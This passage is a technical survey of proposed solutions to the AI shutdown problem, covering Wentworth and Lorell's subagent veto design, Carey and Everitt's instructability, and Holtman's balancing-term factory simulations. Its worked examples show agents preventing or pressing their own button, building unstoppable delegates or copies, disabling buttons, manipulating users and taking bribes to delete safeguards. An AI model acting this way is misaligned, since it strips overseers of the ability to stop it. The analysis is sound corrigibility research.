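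In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth applies the same reasoning to an agent that is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely: the button stays up and V is 0.70, the button stays up and V is 0.80, or people press it. The agent could press the button itself whenever V would be 0.70. Whenever people would have pressed it, the agent could prevent the press and earn 0.80. The chance of a press is still one in three, and average V without a press rises from 0.75 to 0.80, but people no longer decide when the agent stops. Wentworth suspected that the solution involved causality.

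Under these assumptions about the button, neither subagent gains from this exchange. The first subagent expects the button to stay up in all three cases, so pressing it in the poor case doesn't take that case out of its average. The second expects a press in all three cases, so preventing a press doesn't change its average either.

### Betting all influence on the button

Wentworth and Lorell make three claims about how the agent behaves. The first is that the subagents will bet all their influence on the state of the button. They agree in advance that the second subagent will choose the final action if the button is pressed and the first will choose it otherwise. Each gives up control only in a case it treats as impossible, so it expects to lose nothing by agreeing. The agent therefore pursues only B after a press and only V without one.

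*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves a general result about bets of this kind. In its example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever guessed right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 from an even split.

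A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for another. Critch and Russell show that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some fixed weights w₁ and w₂, each of its actions maximises

w₁ · P₁(o) · E₁ + w₂ · P₂(o) · E₂.

E₁ and E₂ are the utilities that the two parties expect from the action, each according to its own beliefs. P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities they assigned beforehand to what the agent has since observed. When the two parties are the subagents, a press makes P₁(o) equal to 0 and P₂(o) equal to 1, so only B's expected utility still affects the agent's choice.

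One commenter asked whether the subagents could be 99.99% sure instead of completely sure. Judging by the formula, they could. After a press, the first subagent's weight would shrink by a factor of 10,000, while the second's would barely change. Starting from equal weights, the agent would keep running only if that were worth at least 9,999 times as much as shutting down.

Another commenter wondered how a subagent can keep reasoning after it sees something that contradicts its assumption. The authors agreed that this was odd, but replied that every agent that plans with causal interventions acts as if it believed an altered model. They added that they didn't yet fully understand how the solution carries over to this case. The contract makes the question less urgent, since the first subagent has no say after humans press the button.

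### How a veto differs from a sum

The second claim is that the agent's first action must be at least as good as the default for both subagents. The agent therefore has to keep open the option of shutting down properly. Suppose the agent's shutdown circuit is worn and fails one time in ten, and the default is to do nothing. The last two columns show the totals an agent would compare if it added the two terms, first with V on its usual scale and then with V a hundred times larger.

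| First action | V if the button stays up | B if it goes down | V + B | 100V + B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing (default) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Work openly | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.70 | 80.9 |
| Work openly and repair the circuit | 0.78 | 1 | 1.78 | 79 |
| Start a process that nobody can stop | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 95 |

The sum is higher for open work with the repair on the usual scale, but higher for the unstoppable process on the larger scale, where 15 extra points of V outweigh the loss of B. The sum in *Stop button* has the same weakness. Under a veto, the scale makes no difference. The unstoppable process lowers B from 0.90 to 0, so the second subagent rejects it however much V it would bring. The first subagent can likewise reject any plan that makes shutdown more reliable but leaves V below the default.

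Critch and Russell's result implies that if the subagents reach a deal that neither could improve without hurting the other, the deal also maximises a weighted sum of the two terms. Open work with the repair maximises such a sum if B has at least a fifth of the weight of V. In an ordinary sum, the designers fix the weights, and a mistake about the scale of V can have the same effect as giving B almost no weight. Here the negotiation determines the weights, and the vetoes rule out any that would lead to the process.

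A commenter argued that the combined agent would not maximise expected utility, because it should prefer a random press to certainty that the button will be pressed or certainty that it won't. An expected-utility maximiser can't have both preferences, since the average of two values is never larger than both. The authors thought this was less obvious than it seemed, because the subagents negotiate over many things at once and a concession on one can make up for another. They expected the subagents to combine into an expected-utility maximiser of some sort, but one whose probability of a press depends mostly on each subagent's bargaining power. That probability would then have the same role as the constant q in Taylor's utility function, and would be a poor guide to what people are likely to do.

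The veto protects only expected values, so it can allow a plan with some chance of disaster. Suppose the unstoppable process is worth 3 instead of 0.95. The subagents could agree to start it with probability 0.1 and otherwise work openly and repair the circuit. B would then average 0.90, no worse than the default, and V would average 0.9 × 0.78 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.002. The first subagent would much prefer this to open work, and the second would have no grounds for a veto. The second subagent can trade any gain over the default for a chance of disaster. If the circuit failed only one time in a hundred under the default, that chance could be at most 1%.

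### The lottery objection

The third claim is that the agent won't try to influence the button, because both subagents assume that nothing in the universe can affect its state. Wentworth and Lorell are least confident of this claim. They note that the agent might gain a reason to influence the button by betting with outside agents that don't share its assumptions.

A commenter disputed the claim using a lottery example. Someone has entered the agent in a draw for a huge number of paperclips, which V rewards, and winning would also make the agent harder to shut down. The commenter expected both subagents to want nobody to press the button after a win, the first because the win would raise its average over cases without a press, and the second because the win would make shutdown unusually difficult and so lower its average over cases with a press.

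To show this with numbers, the commenter described three equally likely cases. In the first, people press the button, and in the second they don't. Both are worth 0 to each subagent. In the third, the agent gains control of the button, which is worth 6 to the first subagent and −6 to the second. The agent's only choice is what to do with the button in the third case.

If the agent presses the button in the third case, only the second case has no press, so the first subagent expects 0. The second subagent averages over the first and third cases and expects ½ × 0 + ½ × (−6) = −3. If the agent leaves the button alone, the third case counts toward the first subagent's average instead. The first subagent then expects ½ × 0 + ½ × 6 = 3, and the second expects 0. Both subagents gain 3 by leaving the button unpressed in the situation where people would most want it to work.

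The authors replied that the commenter had conditioned on the press, whereas their subagents intervene on it. The third case then always counts towards both subagents' averages, because do(unpressed) keeps the button up in all three cases for the first subagent and do(pressed) keeps it down for the second. If the other values stay the same, the results are as follows.

| What the agent does in the third case | First subagent, conditioning | Second subagent, conditioning | First subagent, with do() | Second subagent, with do() |
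|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press the button | 0 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Leave it alone | 3 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Under intervention, the agent's choice makes no difference to either subagent, so neither would give up anything to influence it. The authors say that, from the subagents' point of view, the agent never controls the button. The commenter accepted this.

The authors gave the same answer to a reader who feared that the agent would rig its button to go down whenever things went badly. They added that the design probably inherits the usual faults of causal decision theory, under which an agent considers only what its action causes. Those faults appear when someone else predicts or simulates the agent. For instance, a rival might run a copy of the agent with a simulated button and act on what the copy does. Setting the real button wouldn't set the simulated one, so the authors suggested that the counterfactual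 should also cover every simulated version of the button.

The commenter with the lottery had another worry that intervention doesn't remove. Since the subagents have bet everything on the button, both want the agent to read it correctly. Suppose people walking past sometimes block the agent's camera, so that it misreads the button 5% of the time. V is then 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 and B is 0.95. Sealing the button in a vault full of sensors takes 0.02 off V but prevents all misreadings, so V rises to 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.78 and B rises to 1. Both subagents agree to the vault even though it keeps people from reaching the button, because neither thinks that people affect whether the button goes down.

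### Investments that pay off later

Another commenter thought the veto might stop the agent from making any long-term investment. Suppose the default brings 0 in every period, while investing brings −1 in the first period and 10 in each later period. If an early shutdown is unlikely and the agent's goals are reasonable, people will want it to invest. But the second subagent is certain that the agent will shut down in the second period, so it compares only the −1 from investing with the 0 from the default and vetoes the investment.

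The reply was that this depends on the values the shutdown utility function assigns to the same outcomes. The −1 and the 10s come from the first subagent's utility function, and the second subagent has a different one, which may be entirely unrelated.

The answer works for B as defined so far in this example. The agent shuts down equally well whether or not it has invested, so the second subagent is indifferent and has no reason to veto the investment. But designers may want B to include losses that a shutdown would cause, to guard against ruinous bets. The second subagent would then lose 1 by investing, and the objection would apply again. An agent maximizing V + B would still invest, because over ten later periods the investment adds −1 + 100 = 99 to V and takes 1 from B, raising the total by 98. Under a veto, the first subagent would have to offer the second something worth at least 1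 in return, and repairing the worn circuit would be worth only 0.10.

The commenter also saw a drawback in requiring subagents to be so wrong about the chance of a shutdown, since the error might spread to their other beliefs. The authors agreed.

### Choosing the default action

The default should be an action acceptable to people, because the agent takes it whenever negotiations fail. Doing nothing is the obvious choice, but Wentworth and Lorell point out that the second subagent must then be able to do better than nothing. If doing nothing already gives it the best outcome it can get, it will veto everything else and the agent will never work. In the table above, the second subagent allows open work only because it happens to accept ties or because the worn circuit gives the subagents something to bargain over.

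A commenter proposed keeping "do nothing" as the default and adding another action, in which the agent does nothing and the second subagent receives an extra point. This would give the second subagent a reason to negotiate. Suppose the circuit works perfectly, so that B is 1 after either idleness or open work, and 2 after the new action. The subagents could agree on a lottery with a 90% chance of open work and a 10% chance of the new action. V would average 0.72 and B 1.1, compared with 0 and 1 under the default. The agent would be idle a tenth of the time because the second subagent gains nothing from open work alone.

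Another reader thought that finding a good default was almost certainly as hard as the problem it was meant to solve. This seems too pessimistic for a confined agent that answers questions, since people can cope if it doesn't answer. The objection is more convincing for an agent already driving a car or running a power station, where doing nothing can be dangerous and someone has to specify a safe way to stop.

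### Bargaining over the veto

The vetoes determine which deals are possible, but not which one the subagents choose. Wentworth and Lorell would give the first subagent most of the bargaining power, so that people can watch the agent mainly pursue V and still shut it down later. They leave open how designers could give it that power.

A commenter doubted that it made sense to allocate bargaining power to subagents that can each block everything. Any subagent could demand an equal share and threaten to veto every action until it got one. Suppose that repairing the circuit raises B from 0.90 to 0.99, and that adding a backup circuit would raise B to 1 but lower V from 0.78 to 0.38. The repair alone has the higher sum, 1.77 compared with 1.38, but the second subagent could insist on the backup. If the talks failed, it would lose only 0.09 compared with the repair, while the first subagent would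 lose 0.78. The first subagent could make the opposite demand and refuse to spend anything on repairs. Both subagents would do at least as well under either demand as under the default. The veto therefore stops V from falling below its default value, which here is 0, but doesn't prevent a large loss of V for a tiny gain in B.

Each subagent also has an incentive to commit to its demand before the other does, and if both succeed, the agent is left with the default. The commenter considered several remedies, such as measuring bargaining power by how much computation a subagent may use, or letting some vetoes fail at random, but found problems with all of them. For example, if a veto failed one time in five, the unstoppable process would get through that often.

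These difficulties arise even if the subagents keep to the rules. Another commenter expected them to try to kill each other before the button was pressed, to get rid of the veto, and doubted that the balance would last if one became much more intelligent than the other. Wentworth and Lorell had already said that ensuring the subagents negotiate, instead of breaking out and acting on their own, was one of the problems they were not trying to solve.

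### One subagent for each possible time of the press

With only two subagents, the design covers a single opportunity to press the button. A commenter suggested that over a longer period, the subagents could settle their bet in the first round and give the winner permanent control. If nobody pressed the button in that round, the first subagent would be free to pursue V forever and would eventually destroy the button. Another reader replied that the original model has only one round in which people can press the button.

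For a button that people can press at any time, Wentworth and Lorell propose one subagent for each time T at which the first press could come. It maximises

E[B | do(unpressed before T, pressed at T), observations].

One more subagent assumes that the button is never pressed and maximises E[V | do(always unpressed), observations]. An agent that runs for 30 days, with one chance of a press each day, would have 31 subagents. Each day without a press contradicts one subagent's assumption, and that subagent then loses its influence. After ten such days, 21 are left, and if people press the button on the eleventh day, the subagent for that day takes over. The deal that ended with a destroyed button would now fail, because the subagent for the second day would veto it.

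The veto becomes more restrictive as the number of subagents grows, since the agent can do nothing that any of them considers worse than the default. Thornley's rule of Timestep Dominance, which he explains in the discussion of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, also compares options separately for each possible shutdown time but is more permissive. It forbids an option only if some other option is at least as good for every shutdown time and better for at least one. Blocking the button takes resources that the agent could have used at every time, so the rule forbids it. Investing is worse than the default if shutdown comes at once and better if it comes later, so the rule allows it, but a subagent that counted the early loss would veto it. Wentworth and Lorell said that Thornley's work had led them to think about subagents, but that they didn't understand his conditions well enough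 to say how the two proposals are related.

One commenter accepted that the design might solve the shutdown problem but expected the vetoes to become unmanageable for anything more ambitious. If each of 31 subagents had an independent 1% chance of objecting to a plan, they would block about 27% of plans. Another commenter replied that as the possible press times get closer together, neighbouring subagents become more alike, so their objections would largely coincide. But the second commenter suspected that the agent might then no longer be guaranteed to leave people's decisions alone.

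The first commenter was willing to accept this for a button. But Wentworth and Lorell also suggest using the design for richer kinds of control, with a separate subagent for every sequence of instructions people could give. The meal planner that takes requests for one of five dishes on ten occasions would need 9,765,625 subagents. Their wishes would differ much more than those of subagents that disagree only about when to shut down. Even if each had only a one-in-a-million chance of objecting to a given plan, independently of the others, fewer than one plan in 10,000 would be acceptable to all of them.

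## Successor agents and a working button

An agent with no incentive to influence its button can still leave people unable to stop what it has started. In *Stop button*, B covers only the agent's own shutdown, so B_s stays high in tailcalled's scenario where an AI stops on request but its drones go on to kill everyone.

### Work that carries on after a shutdown

Suppose that in the running example there is a 5% chance that something falls on the button during open work. V_f then drops to 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. The agent could build a delegate that has no connection to the button and takes over the work if the agent shuts down. If building the delegate lowers V by 0.01, V_f is 0.79 whether or not the accident happens. B_s is 1 with or without the delegate, since people who try to press the button succeed and the agent itself shuts down. The total rises from 1.76 to 1.79, so the agent builds the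 delegate. It would do so for any accident probability above 0.01/0.80, or 1.25%.

If people later press the button because they object to the work, the agent shuts down and the delegate continues the work. B and B_s are both 1 that day, so the shutdown is a complete success by the agent's own measure.

In the discussion of *Stop button*, Soares described a bolder version in which the agent builds an unconnected copy of itself, presses its own button and leaves the copy to pursue V. Pressing the button scores 1.00 without a copy, because V_f falls to 0, and 1 + 0.79 = 1.79 with one. The copy lets the agent earn both terms without finding out what people want, and scores higher than the sensor from the earlier example, which scored 1.77.

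tailcalled agreed that the proposal does not prevent this but expected the incentive to be weak, since accidental presses should be rare. The agent may also have cheaper protection. A cover that people can lift might cost 0.005, for a total of 1.795, and the agent would then prefer the cover to the delegate.

But an agent can have reasons to build helpers even when accidental presses never happen. Suppose a helper raises V from 0.80 to 0.90 by doing more work, and connecting it to the button lowers the agent's score by 0.001. The agent scores 1.90 with an unconnected helper and 1.899 with a connected one, so it leaves out the connection.

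tailcalled thought that preventing harmful delegates was a matter of defining an impact measure, a term that scores how much an agent changes the world. The post left this term undeveloped because it had a narrower aim, which was to make the agent's preferences depend on what people want without giving it a reason to manipulate them. One simple version would set B to 0 if anything the agent had started was still running when the time limit for shutdown expired. The unconnected helper would then score 0.90 and the connected one 1.899.

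This version requires a definition of what the agent has started. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) gives the example of a hobby club, started and subsidised by an agent, where people build petrol engines for the agent's cars for fun. After the button is pressed, the agent will probably stop the subsidy. It is less clear whether the agent may disband the club, or whether it must stop members from starting another with their own money. Holtman suggests property rights as a starting point for drawing the boundary.

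Part of the stated goal of the two-subagent design in *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* is that any child agents, and their children in turn, respond to the button without manipulating it. The second subagent can veto a successor that would keep running. A commenter warned that if the subagents are certain what signal will arrive from the button, they may leave the part that transmits the signal out of any copy they make. The authors replied that the subagents are certain only about the button itself, so both want each copy to read it accurately. This reply holds as long as the model sets the button's state. If the model set the signal instead, the transmitter would come causally before the variable being set, and the agent would have no use for it.

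### Stoppable in effect

Carey and Everitt define control by what happens when people ask for a shutdown, whatever the agent's incentives. Their model separates the agent's decision to obey from the shutdown itself, S, which is 0 only if the agent and all its subagents have shut down. As before, H = 0 means that people request a shutdown. U now stands for people's own utility, with 0 as a neutral level, and U_{S=0} is the utility they would get from a complete shutdown. Carey and Everitt call a policy shutdown instructable if it has the three properties from their proof about causal indifference: obedience, or P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1; vigilance on people's part; and caution, or E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

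Such a policy never leaves people below the neutral level on average. When they expect to do worse by letting the agent run, they ask for a shutdown and get one, so they receive the shutdown utility. In every other case, letting the agent run is at least as good as a shutdown. Averaging over both cases gives E[U] ≥ E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

The agent with the unconnected delegate fails the obedience test. When people ask for a shutdown, B is 1, but the delegate keeps running, so S is not 0.

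Soares and colleagues stated their conditions in terms of incentives, which are hard to check without knowing how an agent works inside. Carey and Everitt point out that their definition is easier to test because it concerns only behaviour. The definition applies to an agent paired with a particular person, so the same agent could be instructable with an attentive operator but not with a distracted one. It also permits some manipulation. If an agent cured cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, a vigilant person would let it continue, because they would be better off overall.

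A weaker version of the definition requires obedience only to requests that people actually make, so that P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0. Suppose an agent has dismantled its button but does such good work that people never have a reason to stop it. It satisfies the weaker version because it never disobeys anyone, but not the full definition, because it would keep running if people asked it to stop.

Utility indifference, which compensates the agent for a shutdown, makes it choose the first action with the highest ordinary reward on the condition that nobody requests a shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that this produces a weakly instructable policy, given a large enough penalty for ignoring a request, under four conditions:

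1. Every first action that the agent might choose in this way leaves people vigilant.
2. After every such action, the agent is still able to obey.
3. Whatever the agent does, there is some chance that people request a shutdown and some chance that they don't.
4. Whatever the agent does, a shutdown would not leave people below the neutral level.

The third condition prevents the compensation formula from dividing by zero. The first two assume much of what designers want from a solution, and the productive helper violates the second. Given that nobody requests a shutdown, the unconnected helper is worth 0.90 and the connected one 0.899, so the agent builds the unconnected one. No penalty can then make the agent obey, because it can no longer stop the helper. Causal indifference requires only that some obedient policy exists. A causally indifferent agent counts the penalty k under do(H = 0)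 when it chooses which helper to build, so it compares 0.90 − k with 0.899 and connects the helper.

Their counterexample, in which an agent manipulates a person and then obeys whatever they ask, violates the first condition. Manipulation adds a bonus γ to the agent's ordinary reward. Given that nobody requests a shutdown, the agent compares its reward with and without γ, so it manipulates the person however small the bonus is. Someone who wants a shutdown but fails to request one loses 4. This fits the average utility of −¼ if, for instance, manipulation silences half of the people who want a shutdown, and people who want the agent to continue gain 1.5 when it does:

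½ × 1.5 − ¼ × 4 = −0.25.

Without the manipulation, the same people would average 0.75.

Carey and Everitt also consider an agent that shuts down at the right times without obeying. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user requests, but it still shuts down whenever it should because it has worked out what the user really values. If the user came to care only about being obeyed, the chatbot's policy would give them −1, compared with 0 from a shutdown. They prove that if a policy has both obedience and vigilance, people do at least as well as they would from a shutdown after any change in their values and behaviour that leaves them vigilant. If the policy lacks either property, some change of this kind leaves them worse off than a shutdown would.

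### Going around the button

Designers could write obedience directly into an agent's program. Carey examines this in a system that learns what people value by treating their suggestions as evidence. In one case in ten, a programming mistake has reversed a sign in the system's reward function. In half of those cases, or 5% of the total, the system takes an action that it calculates will produce a gain of 54 but that actually leaves people 50 worse off. This lowers people's average outcome by 2.5. They can never gain more than 2 in the other cases, so they lose on average whatever they suggest.

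A hard-coded rule to shut down on request solves the problem if the system must pass through a state where the rule applies. People can order the safe action, worth 1, and then a shutdown. They get 1 from a system with the right reward function and 0 from a faulty one, which shuts down, so they average 0.9.

Carey then adds a path around that state. The faulty system takes it, so the average loss is again 2.5, even though the rule still works perfectly in the one state where it applies. A large reward for shutting down would draw the faulty system back to that state. But it would also make a system with the right reward function shut down, so people would get nothing from either system.

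According to Carey, a system faces a similar choice if it can remove the parts that carry out a shutdown, or turn itself into a system without a button. Building a successor can serve the same purpose.

### Holtman's factory with a stop button

Holtman's work on car factories includes an earlier version of the simulation with the balancing term. In it, people press a button when they want petrol car production to stop. The press changes the value of each petrol car from 2 to −2, while each electric car is still worth 1.

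The balancing term is a single payment that the agent receives just after the press. If x is the state of the world at that moment, the payment is

f(x) = W_N(x) − W_S(x),

where W_N(x) is what an agent with the normal reward function could earn from x onwards, and W_S(x) is what an agent with the post-press function could earn. Suppose the factory never closes and each step counts for 0.9 of the one before. Ten petrol cars per step are then worth 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200, and ten electric cars are worth 100. The payment is 100, so the agent gets 200 in total after a press, the same as it would have got by making petrol cars forever.

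Designers could also try to balance the incentives by hand. In Holtman's simulations, the agent stops lobbying if each electric car is worth exactly 2 after the press. At 1.5 it lobbies for a later press, and at 2.5 for an earlier one. With the balancing term, the agent does this calculation itself when the button is pressed. Since the term's value depends on the actual state just after the press, the agent also has no reason to build the arm that presses the button after bad luck.

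Holtman then gave the agent two more actions: it could press the button or disable it completely. He varied how many cars the agent could make during the step when it did either. If production fell by 1% or 2% during that step, the agent left the button alone, and people pressed it after the sixth step. If production stayed the same, the agent was indifferent between leaving the button alone, pressing it and disabling it. If production rose by 1%, the agent always pressed or disabled the button, and was indifferent between the two. An agent that doesn't care whether people stop it may therefore disable its button for a small gain in production.

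Holtman's remedy is to make the button hard to interfere with. For example, a remote centre run by people could regularly send the agent signed messages that permit it to continue, and the agent would treat a missing message as a button press. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key. This works only if the agent would gain too little from interfering to justify the effort.

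The balancing term also gives the agent no reason to prepare for its tasks after a press. In one simulation, something will destroy its ability to make electric cars at step ten, and it can prevent this at step three by making one fewer petrol car. It does not, so after the press it makes electric cars for three steps and then stands idle. One step before the press, it also invests in improvements to petrol production that it will never use, even though it can predict the press exactly.

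Holtman addresses this by adding a penalty to the normal reward function. The agent loses 10,000 in any step where W_S(x) is below a threshold of 5. The penalty also applies in the imagined future that the balancing term uses to calculate W_N, so the agent can't escape it by hastening or delaying the button press. With the penalty, the agent gives up the one petrol car and protects its ability to make electric ones.

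### Changing its own goal or building a second factory

An agent can also produce a successor by rewriting its own reward function. Holtman proves that an agent with the balancing term has an incentive to protect the part of that function that applies after a press. Suppose the agent considers a change that would make its future self keep producing petrol cars after the press. This future self would score −200 by the original function, plus the balancing term of 100. An unchanged agent would score 100 plus the same term. The balancing term is based on what an agent with the original post-press function could score, so it doesn't make up for the altered agent's poor performance.

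A large enough bribe can outweigh this incentive. In another simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes the balancing term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts lobbying. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the bribe would have to be about 5,000 cars, since each is worth 2. Holtman warns that such a high penalty makes the agent easier to blackmail. Someone who threatens to alter its reward function could extract a couple of cars even if the threat wasn't very believable.

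Building a separate subagent raises a different problem because the agent can do it without changing its own goal. Holtman lets the agent add a second assembly line for petrol cars, run by a subagent. The agent can build a subagent that stops when the main agent signals it or one that never stops, and both types cost the same to build.

| Agent | Which line it builds | Does it lobby? |
|---|---|---|
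| No balancing term | Stoppable | Yes |
| Balancing term | Indifferent | No |
| Balancing term and penalty | Stoppable | No |
| 90% of the balancing term | Stoppable | A little |

The penalty works here because an agent that had to follow the post-press rewards would do very badly with an unstoppable line. In each step, it would earn 10 from ten electric cars and lose 20 from ten petrol cars, so W_S would be −10/(1 − 0.9) = −100, far below the threshold. With a stoppable line, the signal takes one step to work, so W_S is −10 + 0.9 × 100 = 80.

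It fails for a subagent that makes only petrol engines. The post-press function counts finished cars, so an unstoppable engine factory doesn't lower the agent's utility. Holtman expects a capable agent to keep control of its helpers anyway, because it can't be sure what it will need them for. That seems right for changes of plan that serve the agent's normal goal, but less convincing for changes that follow a press, since the agent plans as if these didn't matter.

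### A dispute about two machines

In the 2024 discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a reader suggested that Holtman had already solved the problem. After spending about an hour with Holtman's paper, Wentworth replied that the solution basically didn't work because the agent would create successors that resist shutdown. Until people press the button, the agent acts as if it will maximise its normal reward forever, and a successor that stops after a press would usually earn less of that reward than one that carries on. Holtman had offered a proof that the agent has an incentive to protect the reward function that applies after a press. Wentworth suspected that Holtman had overlooked how the balancing term cancels everything to do with that function.

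A defender of the paper pointed to the simulation with the second assembly line. In it, the agent is indifferent with the balancing term alone and builds the stoppable line once the penalty is included. Anyone who disagreed would have to believe the simulation had a bug or misrepresented the problem. The defender offered to program any small example Wentworth could describe.

Wentworth proposed an example in which the agent builds one of two machines at the start and can do nothing afterward. One machine makes a petrol car in every step forever. The other does the same until people press the button, then switches to electric cars. Wentworth claimed that an agent with the balancing term would actively prefer the machine that ignores the button. He expected the same with the penalty but was less confident.

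The example is small enough to calculate by hand. The table keeps the discount of 0.9 and adds a third machine, which switches to electric cars only if the agent sends it a signal, as in Holtman's simulation. All values are counted from the button press onwards.

| | Ignores the button | Switches when people press | Switches when the agent signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_N | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| W_S | −20 | 10 | 10 |
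| Balancing payment, W_N − W_S | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Post-press reward plus payment | 20 | 10 | 20 |

If people press the button after six steps, the machine that ignores it is worth 20 at the start, and the one that switches when they press is worth about 14.7. The agent therefore prefers the first machine, as Wentworth claimed. This result depends on how W_N treats the press. An agent with the normal reward function would never send a stop signal, so a machine that waits for one keeps making petrol cars in the imagined future. In state x people have already pressed the button, so a machine wired directly to it switches to electric cars in the imagined future too, and the payment compensates the agent for less.

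This also explains why the simulation showed indifference. Its stoppable line waits for a signal from the main agent, and in the table such a machine ties with one that ignores the button. Even if the simulation has no bugs, it doesn't address Wentworth's objection, because it doesn't include a helper that responds to people directly.

Holtman's proof also still holds, but it covers the different case of an agent that rewrites its own post-press function. There, W_S still describes what the original function could have achieved, so the agent loses by the change. If the agent instead builds a machine that ignores the button, W_S already includes that machine, and the compensating term fully offsets the harm the machine does.

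Wentworth's more cautious claim, that the penalty wouldn't help, is wrong in this example. With Holtman's threshold of 5, the machine that ignores the button triggers the penalty in every step, for a discounted total of −100,000. The machine that switches when people press triggers it only in the first five steps, when a switch is still too far off, for a total of about −41,000, so the agent chooses that machine. A machine that waits for the agent's signal would be better still, because an agent with the post-press function could stop petrol production at once, and W_S would never fall below the threshold.

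A sum of two counterfactual terms needs no separate penalty if its shutdown term counts what the machine does. Suppose the agent maximizes the sum of the normal reward if nobody presses the button and the post-press reward if people press it after six steps. The machine that ignores the button scores 20 − 20 = 0, while the machine that switches when they press scores 20 − 4.1 = 15.9, because it makes six unwanted petrol cars before switching. With tailcalled's B, which counts only the agent's own shutdown, both machines would score 20 + 1 = 21, and the agent would build whichever took slightly fewer resources to build.
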